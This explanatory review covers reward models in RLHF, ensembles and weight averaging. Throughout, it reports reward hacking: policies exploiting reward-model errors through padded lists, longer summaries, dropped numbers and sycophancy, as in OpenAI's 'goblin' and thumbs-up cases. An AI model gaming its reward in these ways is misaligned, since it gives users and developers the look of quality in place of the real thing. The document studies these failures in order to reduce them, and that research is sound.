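# Uncertainty-aware reward modeling in frontier model training: the published evidence

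## Reward models, their errors, and what counts as allowing for uncertainty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgments of their answers. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, because most people can pick the better of two answers even though few could define a helpful one. Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so developers gather a limited number and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict the rest. The language model then trains against the reward model's scores. Those scores are often wrong, and training pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model scores too highly. Researchers have proposed many ways to allow for these errors, from combining several reward models to estimating how reliable each score is. It is harder to find out which of these methods developers use in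 released models such as Llama, Gemma and Gemini.

RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one part of post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward comes from a check, such as a unit test for code or a known answer in mathematics. Reward models are for qualities that no such check can settle, such as tone or general usefulness, and Lambert describes their reward as at best a proxy for the real objective.

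### From preference pairs to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of RLHF that later work treats as standard. The team used it at OpenAI to build InstructGPT from the language model GPT-3. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstration answers to about 13,000 prompts. For some 33,000 prompts, labellers then ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. Each ranking gives a set of preference pairs. A pair contains two responses to the same prompt and a label recording which one the labeller preferred, so a ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs.

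The reward model began as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. The team removed the final layer, which produces words, and trained the model to output a single number, r(x, y): the score of response y to prompt x. The link between scores and labels is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

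Suppose someone asks why their bread failed to rise, and the reward model scores one answer 2.0 and another 1.0. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that labellers would choose the first answer about 73% of the time. A difference of 3 would raise that to about 95%. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the difference. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) conclude in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that preference pairs therefore cannot determine the absolute level of a score. A reward of 2.0 can be interpreted only relative to a chosen zero point, and Ouyang and colleagues chose theirs so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

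Training the reward model means finding parameters that make the recorded labels probable. For each pair the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the response the labeller preferred and y_l the other one. In the bread example the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if the labeller chose the lower. The training procedure adjusts the parameters to bring down the average over all pairs, which widens the gap between scores where labels agree and narrows it where they conflict.

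### Training the policy

The language model now becomes what reinforcement learning calls the policy. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left to itself this process can wander a long way from sensible text, so developers subtract a term called the KL penalty. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an earlier OpenAI paper, wrote the full reward as

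R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives response y, π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the supervised starting model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to produce some response, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the response loses 0.23 points. The average of the logarithm over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Stiennon and colleagues included the term to keep the policy from settling on a single kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

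The penalty weakens the effect of a reward error without removing it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, restate the known solution to this optimisation problem, in which the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_SFT(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). A response scored one point too high therefore becomes exp(1/β) times as likely as it should be, relative to a correctly scored response. That factor is about 7 when β is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Real training runs stop well before this optimum, but the formula shows the direction in which training pushes the policy. A larger β limits deserved gains as well as undeserved ones.

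### Why the scores fail

A reward model learns from responses that labellers have already compared. Policy training then changes the responses, so the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its preference pairs. A more effective optimiser makes this distribution shift larger.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies to summarise Reddit posts, using the same reward model but different KL penalties, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, the labellers' preferences fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two were anti-correlated.

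Ordinary testing reveals little of this. In *Helping or Herding?*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size on the same preference data, varying only the random seeds. On held-out pairs of summaries, the 770-million-parameter models had nearly the same accuracy, averaging 69.3% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But when each model picked the highest-scoring of sixteen new responses to a prompt, a procedure known as best-of-n, two models built on different pretraining runs disagreed about the winner more than half the time. The preference data had not determined how to score responses unlike those it contained. The models' rankings also diverged further as RLHF went on.

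Scoring a poor response too high does more harm than scoring a good one too low. When a good response is underrated, the policy gives it less often, but the loss is limited. An overrated poor response becomes more frequent, and further training pushes the policy towards others like it. Researchers call the result reward hacking, or overoptimisation, in which the policy gains reward by exploiting errors in the reward without producing the quality its designers wanted to measure.

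OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an unintended effect of a reward signal through several released models. OpenAI trained ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality with a signal intended to encourage a playful, knowledgeable style. An audit found that in 76.2% of the datasets examined, the signal tended to score responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other responses to the same problem. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The words also became more common in responses without the personality, and OpenAI suspects this happened because some of the rewarded text had been reused in supervised training data. The company removed the signal, filtered creature words out of its training data and retired the personality. It did not state whether a learned reward model produced the signal, but the mechanism is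 a familiar one in which the reward favors a surface feature that accompanies the intended quality.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The 0.73 in the bread example expresses uncertainty in one sense, because it predicts how often labellers would pick one answer over the other. But it doesn't measure how much evidence supports the two scores. The reward model could output 2.0 and 1.0 for a kind of response that was common in its training data or for a kind that never appeared there. This is why Hahami and colleagues hold that a standard reward model, with its single score, provides no measure of uncertainty at all.

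Some of the uncertainty about a preference comes from disagreement among the people judging it. Ouyang and colleagues' training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and on Stiennon and colleagues' summaries the researchers themselves agreed only 73% of the time. People disagree partly because they make mistakes and partly because their tastes differ. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more labels can measure it better but not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limited data used to train the reward model, and more labels help reduce it.

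*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing these methods, gives the standard way to separate epistemic uncertainty from noise. Across all the reward models that fit the data about equally well, the total variance of a label is the variance of their predicted probabilities p (the epistemic part) plus the average of p(1 − p), the label variance each model predicts (the noise part). If two such models both predict 0.5 on one pair, meaning that people are evenly split, the epistemic part is zero and the noise part is 0.25. If they predict 0.1 and 0.9 on another pair, the epistemic part is 0.16 and the noise part is 0.09. The average prediction is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25 for both pairs, so a developer who looked only at the average would treat them alike.

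*AERO* (2026), which concerns the efficient collection of preference labels, warns that a pair in a noisy dataset may have high total uncertainty but little epistemic uncertainty. Paying for another label on such a pair teaches the reward model very little. Treating all uncertainty alike can also distort policy training, because a method that penalises every uncertain reward will penalise responses on which people merely have different tastes.

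The literature does not always use these terms consistently. According to the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), some "uncertainty-aware" reward models predict, along with each score, a variance that reflects ambiguity in the human data. Bayesian reward models, which keep a range of plausible parameter values instead of one best guess, are meant to capture epistemic uncertainty. *RewardUQ* attributes the inconsistency to different assumptions about where the randomness lies. If every response has one true reward and all the randomness is in the labels, as the Bradley–Terry formula implies, any remaining uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. Other researchers assume that the reward itself is noisy.

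### Strict and loose senses

*RewardUQ* defines an uncertainty-aware reward model as one that outputs a score along with lower and upper confidence bounds that express epistemic uncertainty. These bounds affect the policy only if training uses them, so a training method is uncertainty-aware in the strict sense when it estimates how uncertain the reward is and changes training in response, for instance by lowering uncertain rewards or discarding the samples that have them.

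In a hypothetical example, one response scores 2.0, give or take 0.2, and another scores 2.4, give or take 1.5. Training on the plain scores favours the second response, while training on the lower bounds, 1.8 and 0.9, favours the first. Hahami and colleagues point out that a variance term helps only if it tracks how unreliable the reward model's scores really are. If the training data contain a consistent bias, the model may give wrong scores with narrow intervals, and the penalty will then be small.

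Conservative reward use, the looser category, covers any practice that limits the harm of reward errors without estimating them. The most familiar example is the KL penalty, which depends only on how far the policy's probabilities have moved. A response with a well-supported score is therefore penalized as much as an equally shifted response with a baseless one. Eisenstein and colleagues make the related objection that the penalty does not correct reward errors, and that developers want the policy to move away from its starting point wherever they can be confident of an improvement. They still treat the penalty and better reward models as complementary, and in their experiments better reward models led to larger reward gains for the same distance moved.

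Published lists of remedies tend to mix methods that estimate uncertainty with methods that only correct known faults. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) groups together length-controlled rewards, causal reward modelling, Bayesian methods and ensembles as responses to reward models' poor performance on unfamiliar inputs and their mismatches with human judgment. Bayesian methods estimate uncertainty, whereas controlling for length only corrects one known fault. An ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, belongs with the Bayesian methods only if it uses the disagreement between those scores.

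All these methods apply during policy training. The finished model does not receive the reward model's uncertainty, so none of them enables a chatbot to detect when its own answers are doubtful.

### Three grades of evidence

The best evidence that a developer uses a method is a report on a released model that names the method. Ouyang and colleagues' report on InstructGPT, for example, names the KL penalty. Such a report isn't evidence about the model's successors, because reward schemes change quickly. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. The April 2025 update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release because the model had become too eager to please.

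A test in a developer's research paper is a weaker grade of evidence. *Helping or Herding?*, a careful study of reward-model ensembles by Google researchers, does not describe how Google trains Gemini. Its policies were T5-large, an older public model, and PaLM-2-XXS, a small member of the PaLM 2 family, and the tasks were summarisation and simple dialogue. The ensembles that worked best needed five separately pretrained models, which takes little compute at 220 million parameters but a great deal at the scale of a flagship product. Even those ensembles left some reward hacking in place. A product team could decide from these results that the gain did not justify the extra compute, or could find that the gain disappeared in a pipeline with other reward signals. A research paper shows that a developer knows of a method and has measured it under certain conditions, but only evidence about the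 released model can establish that the developer adopted it.

For many methods and models there is no evidence of either sort, and the use of the method is undisclosed. Other disclosures are partial. In the sycophancy post, OpenAI wrote that it trains with reward signals from various sources and that their relative weighting shapes the model's behaviour. This is direct evidence that a released model was trained with several signals. OpenAI did not give the number of signals, their weights or the rule for combining them, or state whether any signal comes with an estimate of its own uncertainty. The post is equally consistent with a simple weighted sum and with an elaborate method that OpenAI keeps private.

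## Ensembles of reward models

Developers can estimate uncertainty with ordinary reward models by training several and comparing their scores. Models fitted to the same preference pairs should agree except where the data don't determine the right score. One member may badly overrate a strange response, but if the members' errors are independent, the others are unlikely to overrate it too. Most of the research on ensembles concerns whether the errors are in fact independent.

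### From several scores to one

The developer trains k reward models that differ, for example in their random seed, sample of preference pairs or underlying pretrained language model. Each model scores every response, and an aggregation rule combines the k scores into one. This combined score replaces the single model's reward in policy training or best-of-n selection, and the rest of RLHF is unchanged.

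If one response has the scores r₁, …, r_k, the common rules are:

- Mean: m = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k
- Median: the middle score once the scores are in order
- Minimum: min(r₁, …, r_k)
- Mean minus standard deviation: m − λs, where s = √(Σ(rᵢ − m)² / k) and λ sets the strength of the penalty

Suppose five reward models give answer A the scores 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and give answer B the scores 4.5, 0.5, 3.9, 0.8 and 1.3. With λ at 1, the rules give:

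| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.20 | B |
| Median | 2.00 | 1.30 | A |
| Minimum | 1.90 | 0.50 | A |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 1.94 | 0.54 | A |

Two very high scores put B ahead on the mean, but the other rules discount them. If B is an unusually good answer that only two members score correctly, those rules wrongly reject it.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) subtract λ times the variance, s², from the mean reward, rather than a multiple of the standard deviation. In the example, this rule scores A highest once λ exceeds about 0.07. Unlike taking the plain mean, subtracting either penalty makes an ensemble uncertainty-aware in the strict sense.

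Hahami and colleagues derive several of these rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who may shift the distribution of possible rewards downwards but pays a cost for each departure from what the ensemble's scores suggest. The resulting reward is

r̃ = −β log[(e^(−r₁/β) + … + e^(−r_k/β)) / k]

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. A very large β gives the mean and a β near zero gives the minimum. For answer B the formula gives 2.07 when β is 10, 1.30 when β is 1 and 0.66 when β is 0.1. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, it reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the rule of Coste and colleagues with λ fixed in advance.

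That shortcut can give badly wrong rewards when β is small. At β = 0.1, it gives answer B a reward of about −15, although no member scored B below 0.5. Hahami and colleagues also estimate that a variance computed from five scores has a relative error of about 71%. They still recommend the shortcut for small ensembles, because five scores are even less informative about the finer shape of the distribution. Their paper is purely theoretical and does not test this recommendation.

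### Why the members need a common zero point

Preference pairs don't fix the zero point of the scores, so each ensemble member may use a different one for any given prompt. These differences shift the mean score of every response to the prompt by the same amount, so they don't affect the ranking by the mean, but they can change the ranking under the other rules.

A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, but it can change which response an ensemble ranks higher. Subtracting ten points from both of the first member's scores in the example gives A −8.0 and B −5.5. The member still scores B 2.5 points above A, so its predictions are unchanged, and the ensemble mean still puts B ahead by 0.2. But these new scores are now the minimum for each response, so the minimum switches from favoring A to favoring B. The mean minus the standard deviation switches too.

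Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small term to the reward model's training loss:

η · (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))²

The term is smallest when the two scores in a pair sum to zero, so it pulls scores of 2.0 and 1.0 towards 0.5 and −0.5. They set η to 0.01, which gives every ensemble member roughly the same zero point while barely changing the differences between scores. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as "factual" or "not factual", already have a fixed zero point and need no correction.

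### Errors that every member shares

A third answer, C, is a neatly formatted list that never addresses the question. People would give it 1.0, but the five members score it 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.0. The mean and median are 3.0, and the minimum is 2.9. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean lowers the score only to 2.94, because the members hardly disagree. C beats both other answers under every rule.

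Changing the formula that combines the members' scores would not remove an error they all share. If every member makes the same error c, the mean, median and minimum all rise by c and the standard deviation stays the same. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no calculation on the scores alone can separate shared error from true quality, because moving some amount from one to the other leaves every score unchanged. To tell them apart, a developer needs outside evidence, such as a fresh human label or a known answer.

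Partly shared errors limit an ensemble as well. When each member's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean's error is

σ² · [1/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρ]

If the correlation between each pair of ensemble members is ρ, k members are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five members are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above two. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests on real evaluators, four members were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

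Optimisation then favours responses that the ensemble still overrates. For best-of-n selection, Afrin and Shihab bound the expected overestimate of the selected response's reward by a quantity that grows with the square root of log n, so going from 4 samples to 64 raises the bound by 73%. Averaging over more ensemble members lowers the bound, but not below the level set by the error the members share.

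### From game-playing agents to language models

Ensembles were part of RLHF before researchers applied it to large language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint OpenAI and DeepMind paper, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari agents from people's comparisons of one- to two-second video clips. They fitted three reward predictors, each to its own random resample of the comparisons, then normalised each predictor's output separately and averaged the results.

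"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used the disagreement between its three reward predictors to choose which pairs to ask people to compare. From ten times as many candidate pairs as needed, it selected those on which the predictions varied most, though this made performance worse on some tasks. It never lowered a reward because the predictors disagreed, and it relied on a steady supply of new comparisons to keep the predictors accurate. When comparisons were collected only at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring, which led to endless rallies.

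Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, applied the same label-selection approach to a text summarisation task. They made copies of one pretrained model from DeepMind's Gopher family, gave each copy a new random final layer, and fine-tuned each on its own random half of the preference data. Using the ensemble's disagreement to choose 4,096 comparisons for labelling produced a reward model no more accurate than choosing them at random.

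To find the cause, they trained a separate model on all the human labels, treated its predictions as the truth and drew new labels from it. This let them measure an ensemble's real error on every pair and check whether its members disagreed more where the error was larger. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and reached at most 0.36, with 42 members. Even then, disagreement accounted for only about 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's average prediction was still well calibrated, so it accurately forecast how often people would prefer one summary over another, but disagreement among the members was a poor guide to which predictions were wrong.

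Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model. In their view, fine-tuning needs few labels because the model stays close to its pretrained state, but this also keeps the members similar. Their result counts against using disagreement as a signal. They did not train a policy against the ensemble, so it remains open whether averaging several scores improves training.

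### A positive result with synthetic labels

Coste and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge and University College London, studied that question using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, treating its judgments as correct. They used it to label pairs of responses, then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on those labels, most of them with 44 million parameters. They scored the resulting policies with the large model. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. The members of each ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds.

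In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles raised final quality over a single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. Quality never fell as n grew with the minimum or the variance penalty, but it eventually fell with the mean when the labels were noisy.

All the rules did worse in policy training. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty twenty times as large, which reduced performance considerably. During training on noisy labels, the variance among members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised the mean, but only about 20% when the reward included a variance penalty. Optimising the mean seems to have led the policy towards responses that some members overrated, which may explain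 why the cautious rules did better.

Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and adding a fifth model helped little. Ensembling still helped when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy.

These are the strongest published results for penalising disagreement, but the artificial setting probably makes the method look better than it is. Random label flips favour no particular kind of response. Human labellers, however, have consistent preferences and blind spots, such as a liking for longer answers, and every ensemble member can learn the same bias from them. Coste and colleagues called for replications on other datasets and larger models.

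### Google's test of pretraining diversity

Eisenstein and colleagues directly tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion on human preference data. At each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task. From these they built two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a pretrain ensemble each come from a different pretraining run, while those of a finetune ensemble share one run and differ only in the fine-tuning seed.

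The choice of pretraining run mattered even though all the runs used the same architecture and drew on the same body of text. When picking the best of 64 summaries, two of the largest reward models chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% of the time if they did not. A reward model gave its own picks an average score of 2.88. Models from the same pretraining run gave those picks an average of 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. If the last figure is the most accurate of the three, models from the same run reproduced about half of the original overestimate, and an ensemble of them would too.

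The team then compared the ensembles on two tasks with human preference labels: TL;DR, which involves summarising Reddit posts, and Helpfulness, which involves continuing a conversation as an assistant. As evaluator they used a still larger T5 reward model. The win rate is the share of prompts on which this evaluator scored the chosen response above one from the supervised starting model. With the 3-billion-parameter reward models, choosing among 64 summaries or 32 replies, the win rates were:

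| Reward | TL;DR, pretrain ensemble | TL;DR, finetune ensemble | Helpfulness, pretrain ensemble | Helpfulness, finetune ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0% | 87.3% | 81.6% | 80.5% |
| Median | 88.9% | 86.7% | 79.8% | 79.0% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 86.8% | 79.2% | 78.8% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 87.2% | 79.7% | 78.8% |

A single reward model averaged 85.3% on TL;DR and 77.9% on Helpfulness. On TL;DR, a finetune ensemble scored 2.0 points higher than a single model, and a pretrain ensemble scored 4.7 points higher.

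The mean ranks first in every column. Penalising disagreement helped slightly on TL;DR with the smaller reward models, but added nothing at this size. Most of the benefit came from averaging out individual models' errors, which requires no estimate of uncertainty. Coste and colleagues, by contrast, found that the mean was the only rule that failed with noisy synthetic labels. Their random label flips and their search through 12,500 samples instead of 64 may explain part of the difference.

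In the same results, a single larger reward model did at least as well on TL;DR as an ensemble of five smaller ones. Five 770-million-parameter models from separate pretraining runs, with 3.9 billion parameters in total, had a win rate of 85.0%, compared with 85.3% for one 3-billion-parameter model. Five of the smallest models reached 73.1% at best, compared with 79.2% for one 770-million-parameter model. Results on Helpfulness were more mixed, with the five 770-million-parameter models reaching 79.2% and the single 3-billion-parameter model 77.9%. A developer with a fixed budget for reward modelling could reasonably choose one bigger model over an ensemble.

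In policy training, the ensembles' advantage grew as the KL penalty weakened. At the weakest penalty on TL;DR, policies trained with 770-million-parameter reward models averaged an evaluator score of 1.43 with a single model, 1.56 with a finetune ensemble and 2.04 with a pretrain ensemble. Both ensembles used the mean. The smallest reward models failed in every arrangement. When the team cut the penalty from 0.1 to 0.01, the evaluator score of policies trained with these models fell from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single model and from −0.37 to −0.82 with a pretrain ensemble.

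The evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models being tested, so it could share their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for the largest reward models, using as judge PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those data. Ensembles still beat single models, but win rates fell as policy training moved the policies further from their starting point. This revealed more reward hacking than the first evaluator had detected and showed that it had overrated the policies.

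### What the ensembles failed to catch

Eisenstein and colleagues also read the outputs, and found habits that the pretrain ensembles encouraged just as single models did.

On Helpfulness, the policy began to answer in lists. About 8% of responses in the preference data were lists, and they were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. The share rose to roughly 50% after training against the ensemble, and also after training against three of its five members individually. On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. Labellers had slightly preferred longer summaries, and training exaggerated that preference far beyond the data.

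The third task rewarded summaries of news articles for being consistent with the source. The policy learned to write shorter summaries and leave out numbers, both with each member of the ensemble and with the ensemble as a whole, because a summary with few specifics has few chances to contradict the source. Ensembles helped only slightly on this task. Eisenstein and colleagues think all the members led the policy to the same easy strategy.

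These are real cases of answer C. Eisenstein and colleagues explain them by noting that ensembles measure uncertainty better near the training data than far from it. Members tend to disagree about close calls that resemble the training data, but they may all extrapolate in the same direction on responses far from it, and optimisation moves the policy towards those responses. A low spread of scores there reflects the members' common origin more than the reliability of the scores.

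### Cheaper ensembles and more varied ones

Later work has tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need by having the members share most of their parameters. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes one version in which a single large network feeds several small output layers, and another that also gives each member an adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compares three output layers on one 1.3-billion-parameter network with three full reward models of that size. With a 6.7-billion-parameter model used as the ground truth, the two ensembles performed about equally well, and both avoided much of the decline that a single reward model caused.

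That result is encouraging for reducing compute, but the ensemble used for comparison also had little diversity, and the test used the kind of synthetic setting that suits ensembles best. Members that share a network also share its errors, and the test included nothing like the list-format or length hacks that Google's team found with human data.

Research from 2026 has instead combined models from different developers, mostly language models prompted or trained to act as judges. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. The reward was four models' average confidence that a solution was correct. One was the Qwen model in training, and the others were fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator. But as with one evaluator, accuracy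 improved at first and then fell while the reward kept climbing, because the policy had learned faulty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators rated as correct.

This extends Google's finding to models that differ in far more than their random seed. But the experiment tested only averaging, and one of the four evaluators was changing along with the policy, so a cautious rule with fixed members might still do better. Outside evidence worked much better than averaging, as including the correct answer in 1% of the evaluation prompts prevented most of the collapse.

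*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) supports the older result on seeds. Two judges trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model with different seeds had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second seed contributed as much as 0.11 of an independent judge. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the majority of the judges was wrong on 319 items. Removing one cluster of similar judges made the majority right on 150 of them.

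Afrin and Shihab's own experiment gives modest support for ensembles and none for elaborate aggregation. They had every combination of five learned evaluators pick from 32 answers to each GSM8K problem, then checked the picks against the known solutions. Choosing by the mean of all five scores gave a correct answer on 10.0% of the 120 test problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single evaluator. That gap is too small to be reliable on its own, but the five together beat the average single evaluator by 2.8 points, a statistically detectable difference. Using the minimum score, a penalty for disagreement or either of two more complex weightings gave results within about a point of the mean. The model writing the answers was tiny and solved only 3% of problems, so the experiment is weak evidence about large policies.

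### Use in released models

None of these experiments covers the training of a released product. Two reports on released models describe training against a single reward model. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT this way, and *Rufus-Air* (2026), which documents an open post-training recipe, states that the run behind the shipped model trained "against the Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B reward model with a linear length penalty". The length penalty is a form of conservative reward use, and it targets a fault that an ensemble can miss, since every member of Google's ensembles rewarded longer summaries. These two reports are not enough to establish what the developers of Llama, Qwen, Claude or Gemini do.

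A developer can also use a second reward model for evaluation instead of combining its scores with the first's. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, Bai and colleagues, in a 2022 paper from Anthropic, fitted two reward models to separate parts of their preference data, trained the policy against one and evaluated it with the other. The two scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point, which signalled overoptimisation but did not prevent it. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that this gap may understate overoptimisation because both reward models shared the same pretraining data.

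The extra memory and compute that an ensemble needs are one possible reason to use a single reward model. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes up 16 gigabytes of memory, and five take up 80. At 70 billion parameters, one takes up 140 gigabytes and five take up 700. The policy needs memory too, and all five reward models have to process every response in training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calls the overhead prohibitive for large language models, though it also introduces a competing method that needs only one model.

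Coste and colleagues are less concerned about the compute that ensembles require, arguing that fine-tuning several copies of an existing model takes far less than pretraining a larger one. That is true of finetune ensembles, which gained 2.0 points on TL;DR in Google's test, but the larger gain of 4.7 points required five separate pretraining runs. Weight averaging, which merges the members' parameters into one model, removes the extra compute needed for scoring, but the merged model gives a single score, so the disagreement between members is lost.

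## Weight-averaged reward models and their use in Gemma

Weight averaging merges several reward models into one, which keeps part of an ensemble's benefit while using only as much compute for scoring as a single model. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the method for reward models in *WARM* in January 2024. The company named it in its March 2025 report on Gemma 3, part of its open-weight Gemma family.

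### How WARM builds one model from several

WARM stands for "weight averaged reward models", weights being another word for a network's parameters. The procedure has three steps.

1. The developer takes one pretrained language model, fine-tunes it on example answers and adds a final layer that outputs a score. Ramé and colleagues train that layer alone at first, with the rest of the network frozen, and give the same layer to every member.
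2. M copies of this model train separately on the same preference pairs, with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Each copy sees the pairs in a different order and uses slightly different hyperparameters, the settings that govern training.
3. The developer averages the M sets of parameters φ₁, …, φ_M, entry by entry:

φ = (1/M) Σ φᵢ

If a parameter is 0.30, 0.36 and 0.33 in three members, it is 0.33 in the merged model. The merged model is the same size as each member and gives each response one score.

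Each reward model trained for 10,000 steps, with one of three learning rates and one of two dropout rates (the share of the network that training randomly switches off). The reward models could also start from different checkpoints of the language model, which Ramé and colleagues saved after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps of fine-tuning on example summaries. They also tried averaging several checkpoints from a single reward-model run, which takes less compute, but those checkpoints were too similar for averaging to help much.

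Training still takes M runs, although a developer who searches over learning rates will already have many of them. Averaging saves time when scoring responses during policy training. Fu and Xue (2026) measured scoring times in *UMM-RM*, using reward models of 1.1 billion parameters. An ensemble of four took 4.04 times as long to score a batch as one ordinary reward model, while a merged model of their own design took no longer than the ordinary one.

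### Why averaged parameters can work at all

Averaging reward models' scores is always possible, but averaging their parameters can destroy the model. For example, a tiny reward model might have two internal units, where the first detects accuracy and adds a point, and the second detects rudeness and subtracts a point. Another reward model is identical except that the two units have swapped places. Both models give every response the same score, so averaging their scores changes nothing. Averaging their parameters produces two units that each respond to an equal mixture of accuracy and rudeness. Each unit's output weight is the average of +1 and −1, which is zero, so the merged model scores every response zero.

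A shared pretrained start avoids this problem. Fine-tuning moves a pretrained network only a short way, so models that begin from the same one keep roughly the same internal arrangement. Earlier research had found that such models have a property called linear mode connectivity: a blend of two models' parameters is at least as accurate as the same blend of their accuracies. For reward models φ₁ and φ₂ and any λ between 0 and 1,

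Acc((1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂) ≥ (1 − λ)Acc(φ₁) + λAcc(φ₂)

If two reward models are right on 76.0% and 75.8% of pairs, a model made by averaging their weights should be right on at least 75.9%. Researchers have observed this pattern in experiments, but no theorem guarantees it. The pattern does not hold for networks trained from scratch, even when they start from the same random parameters.

Ramé and colleagues tested weight averaging on pairs of reward models, using 92,000 comparisons between summaries of a kind absent from the training data. The averaged models were more accurate than a linear interpolation between the two members' accuracies, and the gain was larger when the members differed more. The effect was small, since all the accuracies lay between roughly 75.8% and 76.5%. The averaged models were also about as accurate as an ensemble that averaged the two members' scores.

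The reward models therefore have to differ enough for their errors to cancel but stay close enough for the averaged model to work, so Ramé and colleagues varied the hyperparameters only mildly. For the same reason, WARM, unlike an ordinary ensemble, cannot combine models with different architectures or from different pretraining runs.

### Fewer memorised labels

Averaging the parameters of several reward models approximates averaging their scores but takes less compute. Ramé and colleagues argue that it also works better than averaging scores when some preference labels are wrong.

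The researchers swapped the labels on 25% of the training pairs, then compared averaging the weights of two reward models with averaging their scores. The weight-averaged models agreed with the swapped labels less often than the score ensembles did, so they had memorised fewer of them. They were slightly worse on the correctly labelled training pairs, equal or better on held-out pairs of the same kind, and better on summaries from new sources. The paper describes the advantage on new sources as large, but the plotted gains are at most about two percentage points.

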